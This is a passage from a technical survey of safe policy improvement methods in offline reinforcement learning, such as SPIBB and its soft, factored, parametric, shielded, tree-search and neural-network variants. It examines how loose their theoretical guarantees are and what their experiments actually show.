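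A clinic can't repeat this check, because it has only one dataset and doesn't know the true performance of any new policy. A useful theorem would still apply to the clinic, because it would hold for every environment with the given number of states and actions. To rely on N∧ = 5, the clinic would have to assume that its patients resemble the test problems closely enough for the same threshold to work.

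Further experiments tested that assumption on gridworld data collected by a uniformly random policy. Both versions were sometimes unsafe with 20 or fewer trajectories and a threshold of 10 or less. The variant also lost its advantage over SPIBB and did slightly worse. The authors explain that the baseline tends to choose better-than-average actions, so an action it rarely takes is probably bad, and the variant can drop it at little risk. But in data from a random policy, an action may be rare only by chance.

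The quality of the baseline also matters. The authors generated random problems with 50 states and four actions, and baselines of varying strength. When the baseline was only slightly better than acting at random, ordinary batch learning was safe and, with small datasets, improved on the baseline faster than SPIBB did. When the baseline was nearly optimal, the authors judged only the SPIBB methods safe in the worst 1% of runs.

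For the nearly optimal baselines, they add that losing half the distance between the baseline and the best policy is still good performance, and that the theorem predicts such a loss. The loss is small, at most about 0.03, compared with an average return of 0.6 for the best policy. But with 50 states and the threshold of 10 used there, the first term of the bound is about 236, which allows any loss, so the theorem doesn't predict this one.

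The formula is so far from practice because it assumes that the estimation errors at every pair and every step all push in the harmful direction, while in most problems many of them cancel out. Tighter inequalities close part of the gap.

The experiments do support the rule of copying the baseline where there are few records. Ordinary learning failed mainly because of actions seen once or twice, and a threshold of 5 is enough to stop the policy from relying on them. This explanation doesn't depend on the bound, and it suggests that SPIBB should also help in other problems where a good baseline rarely takes some actions. However, neither the explanation nor the theorem at these thresholds provides a failure rate for a particular clinic.

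### An error budget instead of a threshold

SPIBB treats a pair with four visits and a threshold of 5 as if it had no data, while a fifth visit would allow the policy to choose that action every time. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with an error budget ε for each state. The new policy must satisfy

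Σ over actions of e(s, a) · |new probability − baseline probability| ≤ ε,

where e(s, a) is an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. One of the error functions they use is √((2/N) · ln(2 · S · A/δ)). For the clinic with 50 states and four drugs, at 95% confidence, this is about 4.2/√N. With a budget of 0.5, the policy can shift 59 percentage points of probability between two drugs with 100 visits each. If one of the drugs has only four visits, it can still shift about 20 points.

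A fast version of the algorithm takes probability from the action with the lowest estimated value and gives it to the action with the largest gain per unit of error. It then moves to the next-worst action, and continues until it has used up the error budget. In tests, the fast version took about twice as long as ordinary batch learning. An exact version solves a linear program in every state, but it didn't perform well enough to justify the extra computation.

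Nadjahi and colleagues derive a limit of εV/(1 − γ) on the loss of any policy whose actions are on average at least as good as the baseline's in every state of the estimated model. To keep the loss to at most 0.1 on the gridworld, ε must be 0.005. Replacing one action entirely with another then takes about 2.7 million visits to each, compared with 8.2 million under the older condition. Shifting only 10 percentage points of probability between them takes about 27,000 visits to each, because the data needed fall with the square of the change. Most of that saving arises because a small change can do little harm. If the allowed loss shrinks in proportion to the change, the requirement returns to 2.7 million.

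The proof also has a weak step. It applies Hoeffding's inequality as if the estimated value of an action were the average of N independent returns. That value also depends on the model's estimates for all the later states, some of which may have few visits. The paper doesn't explain why the inequality still applies.

The limit covers a single round of policy improvement. For the full algorithm, Nadjahi and colleagues also have to assume that the average error one step later under the baseline is less than 1/γ times the current error. At γ = 0.95, that allows an increase of only about 5%. A common action that often leads to rarely visited states could easily violate this condition. The user can't check it directly because it involves the true transition probabilities.

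In experiments on random problems with nearly optimal baselines, the soft version clearly beat SPIBB on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Even the worst 0.1% of its policies were safe except with fewer than 20 trajectories and the strongest baselines. It used a budget of 2, for which the single-round limit at γ = 0.95 is 40 times the largest possible return. The single-round version was no safer in practice and did worse with large datasets. So the soft method seems to use small datasets better than SPIBB, but it doesn't make the guarantee usable at the dataset sizes tested.

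### When nobody recorded the baseline

Both algorithms need the baseline's probabilities to copy them, but the clinic's doctors never wrote theirs down. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates them from the same records. If doctors prescribed drug A at 30 of 100 visits by patients in some state, the estimated probability is 0.3. For a state with no records, every action gets the same probability.

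Their theorem adds a second term to the admissible loss:

(2R/(1 − γ)) · √((3 · S · A + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2n)).

Here R is the largest reward for a single step, n is the number of trajectories, and the allowed failure rate rises by 2δ′. On the gridworld, with δ′ = 0.025, the extra loss is about 5 after 10,000 trajectories. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 25 million trajectories. The term depends on the number of trajectories because visits within a trajectory are not independent.

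No choice of N∧ or ε can reduce this term. Simão and colleagues point out that without it, someone could take an empty dataset, claim that an optimal policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee of matching that policy. Their proof treats the estimated baseline as the policy that generated the data, because the estimate makes the recorded actions more likely than the true baseline does. That argument is informal, since the original guarantee concerns a policy fixed before anyone sees the data.

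The experiments were much more favourable than the theorem. On random problems with 50 states, using the estimated baseline slightly raised the average performance of both SPIBB and the soft version. Simão and colleagues suggest that random errors in the estimate sometimes give a good action more probability, and that the algorithm can often avoid states where they favour a bad one. With very small datasets, SPIBB's worst runs were about as bad as those of the estimated baseline. By around 100 trajectories, SPIBB's worst runs were close to the results with the true baseline.

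The drawback was clearer in a helicopter navigation task, where the state consists of continuous positions and velocities and neither theorem applies. The table shows the share of 1,000 datasets for which each method produced a policy that performed better than the true baseline did on average. The estimated baseline comes from a neural network trained to predict the recorded actions.

| Method | Baseline | 3,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
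|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | True | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB | Estimated | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| Soft version | True | 99.0% | 100% |
| Soft version | Estimated | 76.0% | 99.6% |

With 3,000 transitions, the estimated baseline had an average return of 1.47, compared with 2.27 for the true one. An algorithm that copied the estimate therefore had to make up that difference before it could improve on the real policy. The soft version succeeded 99% of the time from 3,000 transitions when it was given the true baseline, but needed more than 3,000 and at most 10,000 to do as well with the estimated one.

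## Reducing the count with tighter bounds and known structure

SPIBB can need 33 million visits per state-action pair on the gridworld, partly because the bound in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* allows every action to lead to any of the S states and therefore contains the factor 2^S. This factor is inside a logarithm, so it adds S · ln 2, or about 0.69 per state. That is 17 of the logarithm's total of 25.6 with 25 states, and 693 of 705 with 1,000 states.

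Tighter statistical bounds can remove most of this term. Knowledge of the environment's structure can save more data, because it lets a visit to one state-action pair count as evidence about others.

### Splitting each transition into two-way choices

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduces the term by describing the environment differently. Suppose drug A cures 50% of patients in some state, leaves 30% unchanged, makes 15% worse and kills 5%. Three yes-or-no questions can express the same probabilities. The first is whether the patient is cured, and the answer is yes for 50%. The second is whether a patient who isn't cured is unchanged, which is true of 60%. The third is whether a patient who is neither cured nor unchanged is worse but alive, which is true of 75%. A patient dies if all three answers are no, so the chance of death is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05, as before.

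The records split in the same way. Of 100 patients, 50 are cured and the other 50 are not. Those other 50 divide into 30 and 20, and the 20 into 15 and 5. Splitting the records adds no information, and the intermediate steps have no reward or discount, so every policy performs exactly as before. The user never has to carry out the split, because it is used only to derive the bound.

After the split, each action has at most two immediate outcomes, so 2^S becomes 2² = 4. The intermediate steps count as extra states, which raises the number of state-action pairs the bound must cover from S·A to at most S²A². The threshold becomes

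N∧ = (32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)) · ln(8 · S² · A² / δ),

where the original has ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ) after the same fraction. The requirement now grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it.

A second bound applies when there are only two possible outcomes, so only one probability, p, is unknown. Before seeing any data, the user treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If one outcome occurs k₁ times and the other k₂ times, the updated beliefs about p follow a beta distribution with parameters k₁ + 1 and k₂ + 1. The error bound is the width of an interval that contains almost all of this distribution. The formula assumes the two outcomes are equally frequent, because the interval is widest in that case. The formula can't be solved for N∧ in closed form, but a computer can search for the smallest value that works.

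The table gives the number of visits each state-action pair needs for an admissible loss of 0.1 at 95% confidence, with four actions, γ = 0.95, returns of at most 1 and no predicted improvement.

| States | Original bound | Two-way choices | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 million | 18 million | 13 million |
| 100 | 101 million | 22 million | 17 million |
| 1,000 | 903 million | 28 million | 22 million |

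Replacing 2^S reduces the threshold by a factor of 1.8 for 25 states and 33 for 1,000 states. Wienhöft and colleagues' formulas give a factor of about 5 for around 100 states and 10 for around 250, although they report a factor of 10 for around 100. They acknowledge that even 10 million visits per state-action pair is infeasible in practice.

The beta bound's 95% guarantee is also slightly different, because it applies to environments whose probabilities follow the assumed prior rather than to every possible environment. A uniform prior describes a coin of unknown bias reasonably well, but not a drug known to kill very few patients. The choice of prior can matter after a few dozen visits, but it hardly matters after millions.

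A more serious problem with the proof affects both bounds. SPIBB's guarantee depends on the probability of reaching each state where the data allow a free choice. The intermediate steps offer no choice, so the next free choice can still come in any of the original states. Wienhöft and colleagues treat the intermediate steps as copied actions and bound the error only in the first question of each series. The probabilities of the answers to later questions are also estimates, often based on fewer visits.

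If an action leads to 1,000 equally likely states, for instance, a million visits typically leave a total error of about 0.025 in the estimated probabilities. A bound with 4 in place of 2^S would put that error below 0.007. The theorem may still be true, because it concerns the loss of return and many of the errors cancel when the return is averaged over next states, but the published argument doesn't show this.

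The experiments don't settle the question either. Wienhöft and colleagues used the gridworld, a 376-state task called Resource Gathering, and Wet Chicken, in which a boat tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over. They chose a threshold for the original SPIBB, calculated the loss it allows, and lowered the threshold to the value at which the new bounds allow the same loss. Across 1,000 datasets of each size, the beta version began to improve on the gridworld baseline with about half as much data. But they chose the original thresholds by hand because the theoretical ones were infeasible. Anyone could have lowered the hand-chosen thresholds without a theorem, so the results show the benefit of a lower threshold rather than of a tighter guarantee.

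### Describing states by their features

Even with the tighter bounds, each state-action pair needs millions of visits. Suppose a clinic describes its patients by ten yes-or-no features, such as fever, cough and back pain, and chooses among four drugs. That makes 1,024 states and 4,096 state-action pairs, so ten thousand recorded visits provide an average of 2.4 per pair.

Suppose that the next value of each feature depends only on the drug and two of the current features. Tomorrow's fever might depend on the drug, today's fever and whether the patient has an infection, but not on back pain. For each feature, there are only 16 combinations to learn about, and the same records provide an average of 625 visits to each. The model has 160 unknown probabilities instead of about 4.2 million. The saving in data is smaller than one would expect from these numbers, because the errors in the ten estimates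 can add up.

Simão and Spaan (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*, apply SPIBB to such a model, called a factored model. Their bound grows linearly with the number of the model's parameters instead of the number of states. In their experiments, the method could improve the policy with as little as a tenth of the samples that SPIBB needed without the factored model.

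This requires the clinic to know which features affect which others. *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) removes that requirement by learning the connections from data. In problems that factor well, its method needed only slightly more data than one given the structure, and considerably less than SPIBB with an ordinary list of states.

### Pooling visits that share a probability

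*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses a different kind of knowledge, namely that the same unknown probability applies in many places. In its version of the gridworld, the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability p and slips in each of the other three directions with probability (1 − p)/3. These probabilities are the same on every square, so every recorded move provides evidence about p. Similarly, a robot component may fail equally often in many situations.

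In parametric SPIBB, the user labels each transition with a formula such as p or (1 − p)/3, without knowing the value of p. The algorithm then adds up the visits to all state-action pairs that have the same set of labels, estimates their probabilities from the combined records, and copies the baseline only where the combined count is below the threshold N∧. With a threshold of 200, ordinary SPIBB needs at least 20,000 moves before it can choose freely among all 100 pairs on the gridworld, while parametric SPIBB needs 200.

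Pooling also reduces the data needed for a meaningful guarantee. With the two-way bound, the gridworld needs 18 million visits in total instead of 18 million to each pair. At about 20 moves per trajectory, that is around 900,000 trajectories. (Engelen and colleagues print the formula for N∧ without the square on ζ, which would make the requirement ten times too low at ζ = 0.1.) Since p is the only unknown, bounding its error is enough. Hoeffding's inequality then gives about 4.7 million moves, or some 240,000 trajectories, which is feasible for a large website but not for a clinic.

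Engelen and colleagues say that pooling leaves SPIBB's proof unchanged because it merely combines identical experiments, but the experiments are identical only in how the next state is drawn. The proof also relies on at least N∧ records of what happens after a choice while the policy copies the baseline, and visits to other states don't provide those records for this one. This doesn't matter on the gridworld, where all the state-action pairs share one count and so reach the N∧ threshold together. If some pairs remain below it, the guarantee needs a further argument.

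### Ruling out actions without any data

Some actions are bad whatever the unknown probabilities are. To find them, Engelen and colleagues calculate two values from the rewards and a map of which transitions are possible. The first is the return the agent can guarantee from a state even if every chance event goes as badly as possible. The second is the best return it could get after taking a particular action in that state if every chance event went as well as possible. If the second is below the first, no optimal policy takes that action in that state, and the algorithm can remove it.

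In one example, the agent can guarantee a return of at least 0, while another action leads to about −182 at best. Removing that action requires no data and uses none of the allowed failure rate. It also prevents SPIBB from copying the action from the baseline just because it rarely appears in the data.

This comparison misses some bad actions because it ignores probabilities. Suppose one action earns a reward with probability p and another earns the same reward with probability p². Either could succeed or fail, so comparing their best and worst outcomes rules out neither. But p² is smaller than p for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so the second action is always worse. Engelen and colleagues tried to find such cases with general-purpose solvers that check whether a set of equations and inequalities has a solution.

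One solver spent six hours on a single state-action pair of the gridworld before finding that the pair couldn't be removed. Another solver reached the 12-hour limit without an answer. At six hours each, checking all 100 pairs would take 25 days. Engelen and colleagues conclude that this approach is impractical for now, although they used the solvers' default settings and believe a better formulation could help.

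### A hundredfold saving where the structure exists

Engelen and colleagues ran their main experiments in five environments, with a threshold of 200 and 1,024 random seeds for each environment and dataset size. They also ran Rock-Paper-Scissors with a threshold of 1,000.

| Environment | States | Actions | Unknown parameters | What reduced the data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | 4 | 1 | Pooling, by a factor of more than 100 |
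| Rock-Paper-Scissors | 1,321 | 3 | 9 | Pooling, by a factor of more than 100 |
| Resource Gathering | 376 | 4 | 1 | Pooling |
| Pac-Man | 498 | 5 | 0 | Removing actions, by a factor of about 100 |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 300 | Both, with the largest saving when combined |

The savings are large, but they depend on the environment. Pac-Man has no shared parameters, so pooling saves no data there, and in three of the other environments the algorithm found no actions to remove.

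Rock-Paper-Scissors shows both the advantage and the danger of pooling. In each 20-round game, the opponent has a 40% chance of playing the move that would have beaten the agent's previous one, and a 30% chance of playing each of the other two. The nearly 4,000 state-action pairs form essentially three groups, one for each previous move by the agent. If these moves are evenly spread, about 30 games provide 200 visits to each group.

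But 200 visits are not enough to identify the opponent's habit reliably. If the agent last played rock, for example, its best reply is scissors. With 200 recorded rounds after rock, the agent would choose a different reply from the estimated frequencies about one time in six. It would repeat that mistake in every state where it had just played rock, whereas ordinary SPIBB would make separate errors in separate states, which would partly average out. With 1,000 rounds, the risk of choosing the wrong reply falls to about 1%.

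This matches the experiments. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, Taxi and Resource Gathering, some runs produced policies worse than the baseline, and the losses were larger with pooling than with ordinary SPIBB. Raising the threshold to 1,000 in Rock-Paper-Scissors suppressed these losses while keeping the gain in data efficiency.

Engelen and colleagues point out that all the losses were within the admissible loss ζ. But at 95% confidence, ζ is about 41 in Rock-Paper-Scissors with a threshold of 200, and 19 with a threshold of 1,000. The best reply earns an average of 0.1 points per round and the worst loses 0.1, so over 20 rounds no two policies can differ by more than 4 points on average. Any policy's loss would therefore be within either value of ζ. In Taxi, ζ is about 2,895.

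A useful guarantee is still possible in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Since ζ is inversely proportional to the square root of the threshold, reducing ζ to 0.4, a tenth of the possible difference, would take about 2.3 million visits to each group, or roughly 350,000 games. Without pooling, each of the nearly 4,000 pairs would need that many visits.

### A shield built from the records

Galesloot and colleagues use structural knowledge to keep a new policy away from states that someone has marked as unsafe. Their method builds on shielding, which forbids dangerous actions and usually requires a model in which the probabilities relevant to safety are known. They instead estimate those probabilities from the records. The user must supply the unsafe states, the target states that the agent should reach, and a map of the possible transitions. The method then works as follows:

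1. Estimate the probability of every possible transition and put an interval of ±√(ln(2/δ′)/(2N)) around it, where N is the number of visits to the state-action pair and δ′ is the allowed failure rate divided by the number of possible transitions.
2. For each action, calculate the risk of failing to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. This assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals, but also that the agent takes the safest actions from then on.
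3. Forbid every action whose risk exceeds a limit θ.
4. Remove the forbidden actions from the baseline, share their probability equally among the allowed actions, and run SPIBB from this shielded baseline.

With probability at least 1 − δ, each allowed action has a risk of at most θ if the agent takes the safest actions afterwards. But the new policy maximizes return and may take riskier ones. Suppose θ is 20%, and at each of ten visits a doctor can prescribe either a harmless drug or a more effective one that kills just under 20% of patients each time. The shield allows the second drug at every visit, because the patient could still take the harmless one at all later visits. A policy that always prescribes the second drug would kill about 89% of patients. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that the shield ignores past risk to keep the computation tractable.

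The performance guarantee also changes to compare the new policy with the shielded baseline, which may do worse than the original baseline if the shield forbids rewarding actions. SPIBB's proof requires the baseline to have collected the data, but here the unshielded policy collected it.

In tests on four benchmarks, shielding improved both the average return and the average of the worst 1% of runs when datasets were small, but the advantage mostly disappeared with large datasets. The advantage was clearest in a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states. There, at every dataset size, the worst 1% of shielded runs had a higher average return than all the unshielded runs together. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid with holes in it, policies learned from small datasets failed to reach the goal with or without the shield, but the shielded policies avoided the holes.

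Some of this improvement comes from extra information, because the unshielded methods didn't know which states were unsafe or which transitions were possible. The formal guarantee also probably doesn't explain the results on small datasets. One benchmark has 50 states, four actions per state and four possible outcomes per action. At its 90% confidence level, the interval around each probability is about ±2.2/√N, where N is the number of times the action was tried in that state. An action that could lead directly to an unsafe state, but never did so in the data, would need more than 120 tries before the upper limit on that risk fell to the permitted 20%. If no action in a state meets the limit, the program allows the least risky action and any others with nearly the same risk. The guarantee doesn't cover this fallback, which is most likely to apply when there are few records.

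### If the assumed structure is wrong

The bound based on two-way choices needs only the Markov assumption and a finite list of states. The other methods can lose their guarantees if the user's description of the environment is wrong.

The pooled version assumes that the agent slips equally often in all three directions, but in the original gridworld from the SPIBB experiments, it slips backwards 5% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. The pooled model would estimate each of these at about 8.3%, for a total error of 0.067. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the total error would have to be below 0.00125. More data can't correct this error, although the resulting policy might still be good.

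A user could compare the frequencies in different states before pooling them. This would reveal large differences, but confirming that two probabilities are close enough for the guarantee would take the millions of visits to each state-action pair that pooling is supposed to avoid. The evidence for a shared probability therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as the knowledge that the same motor drives a robot in every room.

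A factored model fails in a similar way if it omits an important connection. Suppose drug A is dangerous only for patients with kidney disease, but the model leaves kidney disease out of the features that affect survival. It then estimates one average risk for all patients, and more records only make that average more precise. Learning the connections from data reduces this danger. *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* proves safety guarantees for two algorithms that do so.

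The main danger for pruning and shielding is a transition missing from the map. The shield gives such a transition zero probability, so it may allow an action that can lead straight to an unsafe state. Pruning may overestimate the return that the agent can secure and so remove the best action. The mistake would be detectable if the data included the missing transition, but a rare transition may never be recorded. If an action causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 records of that action contain no such reaction.

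A clinic that isn't sure of its structural model could use the model only to choose a candidate policy. An exact safety test based on importance sampling would then provide the guarantee without relying on the model. However, pooling and factoring don't reduce the variance of the importance weights, so the test may need far more data than choosing the candidate did.

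## Applying safe policy improvement to large state spaces

SPIBB, which copies the baseline for rarely recorded actions, is hard to apply when there are many states. The standard algorithm calculates a policy for every state, which is impossible if there are too many for a computer to list. Spreading the same records over more states also leaves fewer visits to each, so more state-action pairs fall below the count threshold N∧.

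Enough computing power to handle a large state space wouldn't solve the problem of having too little data about each state. Even if a computer could run SPIBB on a billion states, it would return the baseline policy if each state appeared in the data only once.

### Searching from the current state

SysAdmin, a standard test problem, shows how quickly the number of states can grow. An administrator looks after a ring of n machines, each either working or failed, so there are 2ⁿ states. At each step, the administrator can reboot one machine or do nothing. A machine fails with probability 0.05, plus 0.3 for each neighbour that has failed. The administrator earns one point per working machine and loses one per failed machine and one for a reboot. Each extra machine doubles the number of states, which roughly quadruples the running time of the faster standard version of SPIBB, because that time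 grows with the square of the number of states.

Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search*, compute the policy only in the states the agent reaches. Their algorithm, MCTS-SPIBB, uses Monte Carlo tree search, a look-ahead method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. From the current state, MCTS-SPIBB simulates many possible futures in the model estimated from the data and records the average return after each action.

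Ordinary tree search would favour whichever action looks best, even one that occurs only twice in the data. MCTS-SPIBB therefore applies SPIBB's copying rule at every state in the simulation. In the earlier example with four drugs, the baseline prescribes the rarely recorded drugs A and D with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. Each time a simulation reaches that state, it has a 30% chance of taking A or D, in those proportions. Otherwise, it takes whichever of the well-recorded drugs B and C has the higher score:

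average return so far + 2c · √(ln n / k),

where n is the number of simulated visits to the state, k is the number in which the search chose that drug, and c is a constant. The second term is large for drugs that the search has rarely tried, so it doesn't abandon a drug after a few unlucky simulations. When the simulations end, the algorithm applies SPIBB's rule to the current state, with these average returns as the estimated values.

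Castellini and colleagues prove that this policy converges to SPIBB's as the number of simulations m approaches infinity. The error in the estimated value shrinks roughly as ln(m)/m but grows with search depth and the number of actions. If the search stops early, the agent still copies the baseline for rarely recorded actions, because that step doesn't depend on the simulations. But it may choose the wrong action among the well-recorded ones, and neither δ nor ζ accounts for that risk.

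On gridworlds with 9 to 25 states and a network of seven machines, the difference in performance between the simulation-based method and exact SPIBB approached zero as the number of simulations rose from 100 to 10,000. In separate tests with 20 datasets of each size, both methods always did at least as well as the baseline. However, a method that failed on 10% of datasets would have a 12% chance of no failures in 20 datasets.

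Castellini and colleagues then tested larger networks on a laptop, with 5,000 trajectories and a threshold of 5. Exact SPIBB could handle up to 10 machines, and its faster version up to 12 (4,096 states). MCTS-SPIBB improved on the baseline with 13, 20 and 35 machines, the last with about 34 billion states. With 4,000 simulations, each decision took about 12 seconds, which might be acceptable for a doctor but is too slow for a website choosing an advertisement while the page loads.

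### The same 5,000 trajectories

MCTS-SPIBB is still limited by the amount of data available. As the network grew from 4 machines to 35, the reported share of actions that the policy was free to change fell from 98% to 4%.

Even that 4% presumably covers only states that appear in the data, because the dataset is too small for it to be a share of all state-action pairs. With 35 machines, there are about 1.2 trillion pairs. If each trajectory had 15 decisions, as in the other network tests, the dataset contained 75,000 decisions, enough to visit at most 15,000 pairs five times each.

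The improvement probably comes from a few common states. When all 35 machines are working and the administrator does nothing, there is a 17% chance they will all still be working at the next step. That state can therefore recur often, even though most of the 34 billion states never appear in the data.

The formal guarantee is too loose to be useful at this scale. With a threshold of 5 and γ = 0.95, SPIBB's original formula allows a loss of about 7.8 million times the largest possible return. The two-way bound from Wienhöft and colleagues reduces this to about 390 times. With this bound, limiting the loss to a tenth of the largest return would take about 78 million visits to each state-action pair where the policy changes, about a thousand times the number of decisions in the dataset.

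*Scaling Safe Policy Improvement* (Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues) adds a second algorithm, SDP-SPIBB, and reports that both algorithms scale much better than SPIBB on four benchmarks. SDP-SPIBB calculates values the same way as SPIBB but updates the policy only in the relevant parts of the state-action space (Bianchi, 2024). This saves computation but doesn't add visits to any state.

### Teams of agents

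If each of 32 machines has its own administrator, who either reboots it or does nothing, every state has about 4 billion joint actions, more than tree search can try. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) addresses both this problem and the shortage of visits.

An extension of Simão and Spaan's factored version of SPIBB makes better use of the data. In a network where a machine's next condition depends only on its own condition, its neighbours' conditions and its administrator's action, the algorithm counts how often each combination of these occurred, regardless of what distant machines were doing. A joint action is well recorded if all these local counts reach their thresholds.

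To save computation, the algorithm first draws a joint action from the baseline. If any part of it is rarely recorded, the team takes that action. Otherwise, the team takes the best joint action it can find among the well-recorded ones. Rarely recorded joint actions thus keep exactly their baseline probability, and the algorithm doesn't need to list them.

The search for the best joint action treats the team's value as a sum of terms for single agents and for pairs of agents that affect each other. In the Max-Plus procedure, each agent sends its neighbours messages about how much value it could obtain for each action they might take. After up to eight rounds, each agent picks the action with the highest total.

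Bianchi and colleagues prove that this method also converges to a safe policy, but under more assumptions. The transitions and values must split up as described, and Max-Plus must find the best joint action, which is guaranteed only if the graph of interacting agents has no cycles. The ring in one of the paper's tests is a cycle, and the moving drones in the other can form several. An exact alternative works on any graph but was too slow with 16 machines. The proof also assumes that the search's exploration bonus can be divided among the agents, which Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge is still an open problem.

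In a ring of eight machines, the new method reached an average return of about 22, compared with about 13 for MCTS-SPIBB and 12 for the baseline. With 24 and 32 machines, only the new method improved on the baseline. In the other test, drones deliver goods while avoiding collisions. With 16 drones, this problem has about 10⁴¹ states and 10¹⁶ joint actions, and the new method raised the average return from 454 to 748.

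Bianchi and colleagues also varied the amount of data, using eight agents. With five trajectories from the ring, the method's average return was 13.1, compared with 10.9 for the same search without the copying rule. With 50,000, both reached about 22. In the drone task, 50 trajectories gave 412 with the rule and 372 without it. The baseline for eight drones averaged 458 in an earlier test, so the policy learned with the rule may have been 10% worse, though Bianchi and colleagues call 412 similar to the baseline. With 5,000 trajectories, the method beat the baseline, while the search without the copying rule still fell short of it.

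The reported averages, including those for the worst 15% of runs, come from 100 runs at each dataset size for the machines and 50 for the drones. Running one policy many times doesn't test δ, because δ concerns failures across datasets.

### Neural networks and pseudo-counts

When states consist of continuous measurements, almost no state occurs twice, so nearly every count is 0 or 1. Laroche and Tachet des Combes, in *SPIBB-DQN*, combine SPIBB with DQN, a method that trains a neural network to predict the return after each action. Ordinary DQN trains the network towards the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action. SPIBB-DQN uses this target instead:

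reward + γ · (Σ over rare actions of baseline probability × predicted value + remaining probability × highest predicted value among the other actions).

The algorithm decides which actions are rare using *pseudo-counts*, which count an action taken in a similar state as a fraction of a visit. In the experiments, a record of the same action in a state at distance d from the current one counts as 1 − 5d visits, or zero if d is 0.2 or more. For example, ten records at a distance of 0.1 count as five visits.

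SPIBB's proof doesn't cover this version. The proof relies on a finite list of states and on N∧ recorded outcomes of the same action in the same state. Outcomes recorded in neighbouring states may follow different probabilities, and collecting more of them doesn't remove the resulting bias. The proof also assumes that the algorithm finds the best allowed policy in the estimated model, but a neural network may fit the values badly.

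Laroche and Tachet des Combes tested SPIBB-DQN on the helicopter navigation task. They generated 20 datasets of each size, from 10,000 to 30,000 transitions, and trained 15 networks on each dataset. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average at every threshold of 1 or more, and in the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more. Ordinary DQN did much worse than the baseline. With 10,000 transitions, it averaged −0.5 over the 20 datasets, although it had scored 1.7 on a single dataset in a preliminary test. An analyst with only that dataset would have badly overestimated DQN's performance.

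Another test used CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, made harder by choosing half of the actions at random. With 10,000 transitions, SPIBB-DQN scored over 90, compared with about 78 for the baseline and 33 for ordinary DQN. The method can work well with moderate amounts of data, but the useful thresholds were found by testing the policies in simulation, and a clinic would have to choose a threshold without those results.

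### Changing only a few decisions

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* limits where the policy can change. Its algorithm, Decision Points RL, recommends an action in a state only if the data contain at least N∧ visits to that state-action pair and the average return after the action was at least as high as the average return from that state. States with such an action are called *decision points*. In all other states, the algorithm defers to the doctor, so it doesn't need to know how likely doctors were to choose each action.

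Rare states still provide useful evidence. Suppose 100 patients took drug A and then developed 100 different combinations of symptoms, but most recovered. A method that penalizes rarely seen states might avoid drug A because each combination occurred only once. Decision Points RL can recommend the drug because the 100 patients together are good evidence of its average outcome.

The proof uses these averages directly. If each recommended action costs at most e compared with the doctors' usual choice, assuming the doctors make all later decisions, the whole policy loses at most e/(1 − γ). Bounding e requires only the recorded returns and no estimate of the transition probabilities, so the factor 2^S disappears. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

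(V/(1 − γ)) · √(ln(C/δ) / N∧),

where V is the largest possible return and C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ visits.

On SPIBB's gridworld, limiting the loss to 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 visits to each changed state-action pair, even if all 100 pairs count towards C. SPIBB can need 33 million. These visits must come from different trajectories, because the proof uses only one return per trajectory.

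The proof also has a gap, because it treats the list of well-visited pairs as fixed, although that list depends on the data. Replacing C with the total number of pairs would address this and require little extra data, because C is inside a logarithm. Even with the 1.2 trillion pairs in the 35-machine network, each changed pair would need about 1.2 million visits.

The paper tests Decision Points RL on a 10×10 gridworld with data from a careless expert that acts optimally except in a few states, where it takes the worst action 90% of the time. The 500 datasets contained 10 to 500 trajectories each. With a threshold of 20, Decision Points RL matched the other methods' average performance and was safer in the worst runs. SPIBB did worse in its worst runs when it had to estimate the expert's probabilities.

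For continuous states, the algorithm pools records within a radius r and assumes that the true values of an action at nearby points differ by at most ε. The printed bound adds 3ε to the total loss. But the proof adds these errors to the loss from each action, so the 3ε should apparently also be multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95. The user generally can't measure ε from the data.

The paper reports that this version learned good policies on all five Atari games tested, using 100,000 samples from each. The best settings were chosen separately for each game. The main text describes the data as coming from an expert who takes the worst action half the time, while the appendix describes an expert who follows a partly trained policy half the time.

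### Intensive-care records

The most realistic test used hospital records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Each state had 29 features, and the 16 actions combined four levels of fluids with four levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. Training used 500 trajectories containing 28,944 transitions, choosing settings used another 500 trajectories, and the final evaluation used a further 1,000.

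With a threshold of 50, the algorithm deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time. Its policy was the only one with a higher estimated value than the doctors' own. The estimate comes from past records, since no patient was treated under the new policy.

If γ is 0.95, this dataset can't provide a useful bound here either, whatever the threshold. Even if only one region of the state-action space met the threshold and ε were zero, the bound would allow a loss of about 3.5 times the largest possible return. If all 500 patients had passed through that region and the threshold were 500, the bound would still allow a loss of 1.1 times that return.

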